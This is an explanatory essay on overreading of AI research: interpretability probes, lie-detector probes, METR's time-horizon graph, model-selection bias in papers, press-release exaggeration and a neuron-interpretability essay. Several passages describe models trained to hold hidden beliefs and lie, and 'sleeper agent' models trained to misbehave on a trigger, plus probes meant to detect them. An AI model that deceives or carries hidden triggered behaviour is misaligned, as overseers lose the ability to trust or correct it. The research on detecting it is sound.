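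*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a control test of the world map on a much smaller model, Pythia-160m. A probe on the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, had an R² of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant. This supports the claim that training added spatial information, but most of the score did not depend on the trained layers. The test does not show how much of the largest Llama 2 model's 0.91 depends on its trained layers.

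### From true statements to lies

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two language models and trained an MLP probe on the activations to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, a sensible guard against learning facts about one topic.

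The title still goes beyond the experiment. The labels recorded whether a statement was true, while a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In the main test, the models processed statements they were given. Azaria and Mitchell also tested statements that a model had generated, but a model that generates a false statement may simply be mistaken. So even a perfect score would not have shown that the probe could detect when a model was lying.

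The probe may not have detected truth either. One reply was titled "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models", and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) warns that such probes may have found other features that correlated with truth in their training data. More encouragingly, the same paper used carefully chosen statements and found that larger models represented truth more abstractly, in a way that carried over between topics and sentence structures. Its interventions also pointed to a small group of activations that affected the output. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe to altered versions of statements, and its subtitle is "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance".

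Researchers now define lies more carefully. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The study also tests its probes on types of lie they were not trained on.

Such tests are necessary because detectors often fail in new settings. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character, which a probe that detected only the role-play could not do.

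*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified by reading the models' written reasoning. When a prompt led models to lie, detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A language model that judged the written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concluded that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

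### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects cases in which probes, saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and causal methods produced plausible findings from networks with random weights. Its proposed remedy starts with comparing trained networks to randomised ones. Probes for parts of speech beat a simple guess at every layer of BERT, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomised versions of the model. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the vectors that identify the words and survives a pass through random layers.

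The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar". A larger sample can make a score more precise, but it does not justify claiming that the network computes something when the researcher has measured only decodability. It also cannot show which of several explanations is right when they fit the results equally well. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report which rival explanations they ruled out and which remain. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses.

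Critics can overread control tests too. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human descriptions of concepts from BERT's embeddings, then shuffled the descriptions and tried again. They write that the shuffled data reached "nearly the same scores", but in their table shuffling lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.10 on one dataset and from 0.74 to 0.30 on another. A different test supports their scepticism better. When they replaced only the categories that concepts belong to with random ones, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.23, so a high score is poor evidence that the embeddings contain those categories.

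Even a probe and a removal test together may not establish what a component does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Disabling a small set of heads damaged one model's answers to questions about adding and subtracting times. A probe could read information about the task from these heads, and restoring the activations of the most important one repaired 82% of the damage. These results may not establish that this head signals whether to add or subtract, though that would be a natural reading of them.

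Quirke tested that idea by copying the head's activations from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But when both questions asked for the same operation, the corresponding log-probability rose more, by 1.34. The head therefore carried general information about the prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

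Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 planned combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them. The method can detect transferable information, since it did so in some cases where Quirke had reason to expect it. But Quirke warns that the results do not rule out a transferable instruction in other components or settings.

### What probes do well

Barez and colleagues compare appropriate and inappropriate uses of probes in a table, which in slightly shortened form reads:

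| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Establishing that information is present | Claiming that the model uses it |
| Comparing how strongly layers encode it | Concluding from a low score that it is absent |
| Checking for encoded sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone |
| Suggesting hypotheses for causal tests | Using probe results as support for causal hypotheses |
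| Early detection, or deciding what to examine further | Evaluating alignment or safety from probe results |

The warning about low scores corrects a claim in Elazar and colleagues' *Amnesic Probing* that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. The probe may be too weak to find the information. Yanai Elazar is an author of both papers.

The ban on using probe results to support causal hypotheses seems too strict. Probe results can't replace an intervention, but a researcher should be less confident that the model uses a property if several good probes fail to decode it, and somewhat more confident if they succeed.

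Probes are most useful when a user needs only to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024. To build their probe, MacDiarmid and colleagues took pairs of short dialogues in which the model answered "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. This method required no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

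When they ranked new inputs by their position along this direction, an input with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. They think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. The direction therefore may not represent danger, and the result does not explain how the sleeper agent works. A probe can serve as an alarm without explaining anything, but its users need to know how often it misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms. The 99% figure comes from models with an artificial trigger, and Cooney's results give reason to doubt that probes would perform as well on other kinds of hidden behaviour.

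## Are AI evaluation results overread in the same way?

Most evaluations of AI models test what a model does without looking inside it. People overread these results too, even though a result such as "the model fixed the bug" seems to need less interpretation than a probe score or a coloured X-ray. The best-known case is a graph from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and safety of advanced AI models, which many readers wrongly think shows how many hours of work an AI can do. Researchers also underestimate AI when they test one weak or outdated model and conclude that AI in general cannot do a task.

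### How METR builds the graph

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed comparing models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured by human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where there are no usable times, a researcher estimates one.
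2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rates as tasks get longer.
4. The model's headline score is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

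where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any other success rate,

t = h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which roughly matches METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is 12 × 0.25<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. Someone reporting the same test results could therefore give the horizon as 12 hours or about one hour, depending on whether they require a 50% or an 80% success rate.

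METR plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date. METR's follow-up study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), summarises the original finding that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

### The builders' warnings

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, published a note for METR about the paper's limits. Kwa still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR's web page for its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, corrects several of the same mistakes.

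| Common reading of a five-hour horizon | METR's correction |
|---|---|
| The AI can work alone for five hours | The hours are human working time, and AI models are usually several times faster |
| The figure is exact | Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 h 49 min had a 95% interval from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| It covers all intellectual work | The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
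| The AI can replace an employee for five hours | The contractors were new to each project, so an experienced employee might need much less time |
| People can safely hand over any task under five hours | Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more |

Horizons differ greatly between domains. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

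A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on about a third, and always failed on the rest, where retrying won't help.

Readers also cannot use the formula to find the length of tasks that a model completes almost perfectly. With the values above, it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but Kwa warns that METR's data cannot support any such figure. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and if even 2% of the tasks were broken, every model could end up with a horizon of zero.

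### How much the analysis matters

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. In another note later that month, METR examined how other reasonable choices would change the results. The task suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the estimates for the best models depended heavily on assumptions.

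| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Rough allowance for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Only non-public tasks, with the allowance for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because removing Opus 4.6's failures on a few very easy tasks lowered its 50% horizon. The curve could fit those failures only by falling more gently, and a gentler curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

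METR asked Anthropic about the drop on non-public tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them were probably legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

All of these figures fall within METR's margin of error, but only because the margin is very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. A larger set of tasks has narrowed the interval for slightly weaker models. For Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found an estimate of about 4.9 hours in METR's data file in October 2026, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which is much narrower than the one Kwa quoted.

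The method has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded task suite nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026 METR released results from much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR had models design new AI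 evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

### What people did with the graph

In February 2026 Kwa predicted in *MIT Technology Review* that other people would strip out METR's caveats. This has happened even in articles about how people misunderstand METR's graph. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argues that a measure loses precision when it becomes a meme, and quotes a METR employee complaining that people read too much into the graph. But Thompson writes that Opus 4.6 "could complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours", leaving out the 50% success rate and the margin of error. The sentence also repeats METR's February figure, which had been lowered to about 12 hours two weeks before the article appeared.

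Newsroom America notes that people often misinterpreted the original graph, but it also misreports the graph itself. Its summary gives the original doubling time as four months. The long-run figure was seven months, and four months reflected only a possible recent acceleration.

Specialists make slips of this kind too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a data page from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a model's score as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". It then explains the correct method, under which a model fails about half the tasks at its horizon and completes some longer ones. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, states the 50% success rate in the chart's description but sums the chart up as showing the length of work that AI "can complete reliably", which overstates what a 50% success rate means.

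Forecasters have generally been more careful with the numbers. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. An estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and Cotra decided the forecast had been much too conservative. Cotra reported the full interval and said nobody should take the exact number literally. The low end of that interval, 5.3 hours, is only slightly above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the jump is weaker evidence of faster progress than it appears from the two headline figures. It is still some evidence, because the errors for different models are correlated, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply.

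Other forecasts depend on extending the trend well beyond software. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's doubling times to revise a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, might arrive. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It calls this "suggestive of" AGI in about three years, although it also predicts that growth will slow. Such forecasts may be right, but they need separate evidence that progress on tidy software tasks will carry over to other work.

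Kwa called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people. Forecast dates also depend on how the trend is extended. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how time horizons grow moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

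The graph has also reached policy readers. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox draws four "policy-relevant observations" from it, the first being that "AI capability progress is very fast". Fox warns that the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is probably noisy, and also shows the 80% version of the graph, where the horizons are shorter but the exponential trend remains. This use of the graph is reasonable because the trend is better supported than any one model's score.

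METR itself contributed to some of the overreading. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis praised the technical paper for describing its scope carefully, but complained that METR's blog and social media posts had dropped the qualifications. The blog announcement, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), did include the important caveat that it was unclear how the results corresponded to real-world impact, but its title did not mention software. METR has since changed "Long Tasks" in the paper's title to "Long Software Tasks".

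### Is the graph itself any good?

Some critics think the caveats are irrelevant because the measurement is unsound. Marcus and Davis argue that human time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty. They say one could assemble a reasonable set of questions that took people 30 seconds on average, and another set that took 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might score 50% on both. For instance, the time someone needs to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length.

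This is a good argument against treating a horizon as a general property of a model. It is a weaker argument against comparing models on the same tasks, where the time a task takes humans has in practice strongly predicted models' success. Kwa acknowledges an exception, a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success rates, although price should be a decent proxy for working time.

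In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin attacks the human times themselves. METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task on average in the main dataset. It paid them by the hour, so slower workers could earn more, though it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on problems from its own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also points out that METR's intervals do not allow for errors in the human times, and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved".

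Defenders reply that such errors would not change the doubling time, because if every human time is five times too long, every model's horizon is also five times too long. Witkin objects that the errors may be larger for long tasks, where expertise probably saves more time. That would make progress look faster than it is.

As a rough calculation, suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The ratio of longest to shortest, about 10,000 to 1 by METR's times, would then really be about 2,000 to 1, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 7 × ln(10,000)/ln(2,000), or about 8.5 months. If the times for the longest tasks were eighteen times too long, the doubling time would be about 10 months. The trend would therefore still be exponential and rapid even with errors as large as those Witkin cites.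 Such errors could matter more for claims that progress sped up in 2025, because those claims depend on the longest tasks, most of which have only estimated times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting the contractors' failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, so not every correction supports the critics. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger contractors had taken the harder tasks, a pattern that might change the doubling time.

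Equal steps on the graph may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

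The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is harder to dismiss. Witkin notes that in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the graph with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times longer than those Google reported. Naam converted scores from a different index into METR-style horizons, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a factor of 33 is a strong reason not to plan staffing from the graph.

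Kwa defends a narrower claim than most of those based on the graph. Kwa considers the important results to be the long-run doubling time of six to seven months on software and research tasks and a rough projection that models will reach a one-month horizon in 2030, rather than any one model's score. The evidence for the doubling time has held up well.

### When one model stands for all of AI

Misreadings of METR's graph mostly exaggerate what AI can do. Many academic papers could lead readers to underestimate it, because they test an old or cheap model but present their conclusions as being about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 records. They used a language model to screen the titles and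 abstracts, and it picked out 18,574 papers that tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They also used it to record which models each paper tested and whether the conclusion was about those models or about AI in general.

After a statistical correction, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a category (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). To illustrate the danger, they describe an invented clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools or extended reasoning. The abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, and a doctor has no way of knowing that the researchers tested only one weak system.

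The 52.5% is not a rate of false claims, because it includes generalisations from a model's success as well as from a model's failure. If one model passes a legal exam, it is fair to say that AI can pass the exam. Generalising from a failure is much riskier, because other models may still pass.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time, using Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could check gave the date of testing, so most of the dates used to calculate that gap are estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a score for the model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about choosing models, so the size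 of the typical gap remains uncertain.

Missing settings make the results even harder to interpret. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist to fix such omissions. They did not rerun any of the tests, and they stress that a finding can still be correct when the model tested was far from the best available. A newer model might also fail the invented diagnosis test, for example.

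METR's graph can also lead readers to underestimate AI capabilities. After its last logged update in May 2026, METR's page had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The highest point on the graph may therefore be well below what the best AI can do, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

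## At which step do the warnings disappear?

In health research, many warnings are missing before journalists get involved, because the scientists never wrote them or the press release left them out. Most of the measurements come from that field, where researchers have compared papers with the resulting press releases and news stories. How far these measurements apply to AI research is uncertain, partly because AI developers often announce findings directly on a blog or social media.

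### From the paper to the press release

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compares 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. It counts a statement as exaggerated only if it went beyond the paper. For example, if the paper said that drinking wine was associated with cancer, a release saying that wine "increases" the risk was exaggerated.

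| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news stories when the release was exaggerated | Share of news stories when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal, cell or simulation results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The universities gained little, if any, extra news coverage by exaggerating. Releases with an inflated causal claim led to at least one news story 57% of the time, compared with 50% for other releases, a difference that could be due to chance.

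These figures are correlations too. Some findings may be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a journalist could overstate the same one independently. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so copying probably explains much of the pattern. The result for advice is the weakest. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that it did not replicate in a later sample. They suspect that exaggerated advice is hard to define, since newspaper readers may need different advice from medical journal readers.

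Bratton and colleagues examined whether press offices had become more careful after the 2014 study attracted attention. Among releases about correlational research, the share with an overstated causal claim fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, though the fall may have had other causes. These rates exclude releases about papers that already made a causal claim, as an estimated 40% of the 168 papers they checked did.

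These figures give a rough idea of where overstatement begins. Of 100 correlational papers in 2014, about 40 would overstate the evidence. Press officers would add an overstatement to about 17 of the other 60. Journalists overstated about 15% of stories based on careful releases, so they would add an overstatement to six or seven of the remaining 43. At the 2015 rate, press officers and journalists would each add about eight. The calculation assumes one news story per paper and treats every causal claim from correlational data as an overstatement, although a large, well-controlled study can sometimes justify one. Even if half of the 40 papers were justified, overstatement would still begin most often in the paper.

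The evidence on AI papers is consistent with this. Joshi and colleagues found overstated causal wording throughout interpretability papers. Gringras and Salahshoor found conclusions about AI in general, based on tests of particular models, in about half of the abstracts they studied.

### Do journalists cut the caveats?

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature* to the university releases. Only 14% of the releases about correlational research contained a caveat about cause and effect, such as a warning that people with more vitamin D might just be healthier in general.

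When a press release included a caveat, 46% of the resulting news stories included one too, compared with 10% when it did not. For caveats about health advice, the figures were 47% and 8.5%. Journalists therefore often kept a release's caveat, but they left it out more than half the time.

The abstract of the 2016 study reports these differences as odds ratios of 9.6 for advice and 9.5 for causal claims. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. For causal claims, the percentages above give

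(0.46/0.54) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 7.7.

This is close to the 7.6 in the study's results section but lower than the 9.5 in its abstract. Readers might also take an odds ratio of 9.5 to mean that caveats were nine or ten times as common, but 46% is less than five times 10%.

Caveats did not seem to discourage journalists from covering a press release. News outlets covered 63% of releases with a caveat about cause and effect, compared with 47% of those without one. They covered 48% of releases with a caveat about advice, compared with 56% of those without one, but that gap could easily be chance. Sumner and colleagues warn that if caveats became common, journalists might ignore them more often.

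The journals' press releases also exaggerated less than the universities' did. About 21% of the journ
releases on correlational research inflated the causal claim, compared with 33% of the universities'. Scientists tend to be less involved in writing journal releases, so this is some evidence against the idea that scientists restrain overenthusiastic press officers.

### A trial of adding caveats

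Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether caveats added to press releases would appear in the news. Nine British press offices sent them drafts of 312 releases. For each one, the researchers randomly chose whether to suggest a statement on what the study could show about cause and effect, more careful wording for the main claims, both, or neither. For correlational studies, the statement was a caveat. The press officers could reject any suggestion. The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories for statements about cause and effect.

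| Comparison | Stories with a statement |
|---|---|
| By assigned group: statement planned, or not planned | 15% against 10% |
| As treated: statement in the published release, or not | 20% against less than 1% |

The gap is smaller when releases are compared by assigned group, because many releases did not match their assignment. Press officers rejected about 40% of the suggested statements, and some releases in the other groups already contained one. After adjusting for differences between press offices, the researchers estimated that 40% of releases in the groups assigned a statement had one when published, compared with 17% in the other groups.

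Among the releases journalists saw, the share with a statement therefore differed by only 23 percentage points between the two sets. If a statement in a release leads to one in 20% of stories, that difference should produce a gap in the news of 0.23 × 20, or about five points, which matches the gap the trial found. This match is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends on the adjustment, which lowers the share of releases with a statement in the first set from 72% to 40%.

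Only the comparison by assigned group can directly support a causal claim, because chance decided which releases went into which group. In the as-treated comparison, press officers' choices affected which releases had statements, so those releases may have differed from the others in other ways, for example by covering studies that more careful journalists tend to report.

But the difference by assigned group was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.9 to 2.6, so the suggestions may have had no effect or a substantial one. The as-treated result makes an effect more plausible, since journalists read the releases and almost never included such a statement unless the release did. When the release did include one, 80% of stories still left it out.

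The trial gives slightly better evidence that wording matters. For releases assigned to receive suggestions for more careful claims, 56% of news headlines matched the strength of the evidence, compared with 52% for other releases. The difference was small but statistically significant. More careful releases did not get noticeably less coverage.

### How citations turn a hypothesis into a fact

Scientists can lose a caveat even when the media are not involved. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres.

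Greenberg mapped 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the claim. Four papers with supporting data received 94% of the citations to original data, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received 6%. Many other papers had no data on the question but repeated the claim and cited earlier papers, making the support look much larger than it was. Some scientists also stated the idea as fact and cited a paper that had only proposed it as a hypothesis. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful applications for public research grants.

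This is one case, so it does not show how often citation creates false certainty. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), by Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge, covers citation errors more broadly. It combines 28 studies in which researchers checked citations against the cited papers. About 25% of the citations misreported the source in some way, and about 12% contained a major error, such as citing a paper for a claim it did not support. The rates varied widely between studies.

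Such errors can accumulate if people cite a paper without checking the original. Suppose each person in a chain relies only on the previous paper and has a 12% chance of making a major error. After three citations, the chance of at least one major error is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. The "homemaker" analogy spread similarly, without the exclusion rule that Bolukbasi and colleagues had disclosed in their appendix.

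### Summaries written by AI

Many people now read a summary by a language model instead of the abstract. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to look for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a paper might report that a treatment "was effective" in the patients studied, while the summary says it "is effective".

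Most of the models broadened conclusions even when the researchers asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people.

Some of these changes may be harmless, since readers don't always take the present tense to mean "for everyone". The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and the newer ones tended to do worse. The rates may be quite different for the models people use now.

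### "Neural networks are already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay about neurons, the units in a neural network's layers. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying individual neurons and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that people or models then label.

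In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that they had misread the evidence and that most neurons are understandable after all. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect a V shape shared by cats' faces and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Cammarata in *MIT Technology Review*.

The essay has clear caveats. It is labelled an "informal research essay and working hypothesis" at the top of the page. Its main figure comes from "preliminary audits" of one language model, Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. According to a long note, the figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. Cammarata had tried leaving the figure out, but early reviewers "felt unanchored without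 even a rough number".

After Cammarata improved an image model's design, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

But the title states the hypothesis as a fact, and the introduction says "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". Someone who read only those lines could reasonably think Cammarata was announcing an established result.

The headlines that followed were at least as confident. The Chinese technology site Leiphone published *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which announces that everything has been overturned, that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The article explains that the figure applies to the last layer of modern image models, but the headline omits this limit. The headline of *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) attributes the claim to a researcher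 who had helped to establish the opposite view but, like the essay's own title, leaves out the words "working hypothesis".

Some AI researchers were just as enthusiastic. Leiphone reported that one at OpenAI called the essay an important moment in the history of science, and *Media Monitor* reported that another researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that some people had taken the claims too far, that the work was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The magazine called the essay an "explosive claim that's upended the AI world" in the interview's headline.

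Other researchers were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, which is close to Cammarata's own label. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic impression, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could describe the main function of most neurons and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce an answer.

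The essay also interested people making important decisions. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. His interest does not mean that he misunderstood the essay.

Later studies support parts of the hypothesis, but they are easy to overread too. In November, Cammarata and four colleagues published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. "Sparse" means that only a small share of them matter at any moment. In one test, the researchers kept the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction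 error rose by only 2.9%.

All of the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. That study tested 23 models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) grew about twentyfold, which matters to anyone who hopes to read them all. The study's title goes too far in the other direction, because the study tested only sparsity, not whether people can understand what the neurons do.

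A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without ever contributing both at once, so the result does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

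It is also unclear how well the findings hold for unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked which prompts and documents it was based on, and suggested trying gibberish and malicious prompts. Safety researchers care about such cases because they want to explain and predict behaviour nobody has seen.

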